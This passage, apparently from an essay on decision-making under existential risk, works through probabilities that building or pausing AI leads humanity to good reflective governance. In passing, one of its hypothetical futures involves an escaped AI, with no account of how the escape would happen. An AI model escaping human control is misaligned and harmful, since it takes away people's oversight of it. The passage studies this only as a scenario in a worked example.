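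A follower of this approach has to predict whether humanity will reach good reflective governance, as well as whether it will survive. In the AI example, suppose only the futures worth 90 have good reflective governance. Building and pausing then each have a 75% chance of reaching it, so they tie. In the revised example, building still has a 75% chance and pausing has none, so building is the better option under the new target.

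But those figures leave out the chance of surviving in worse circumstances and recovering later. Suppose the future worth 30, where humanity pauses and so avoids an escaped AI, has an even chance of eventually developing good governance, and so does the future worth 40. In the original example, pausing then has an 85% chance of success and building 77.5%, so pausing is better. In the revised example, the chances are 10% and 77.5% if the stifling future worth 50 cannot recover, so building is better. Pausing is better only if that future has more than a 90% chance of recovering.
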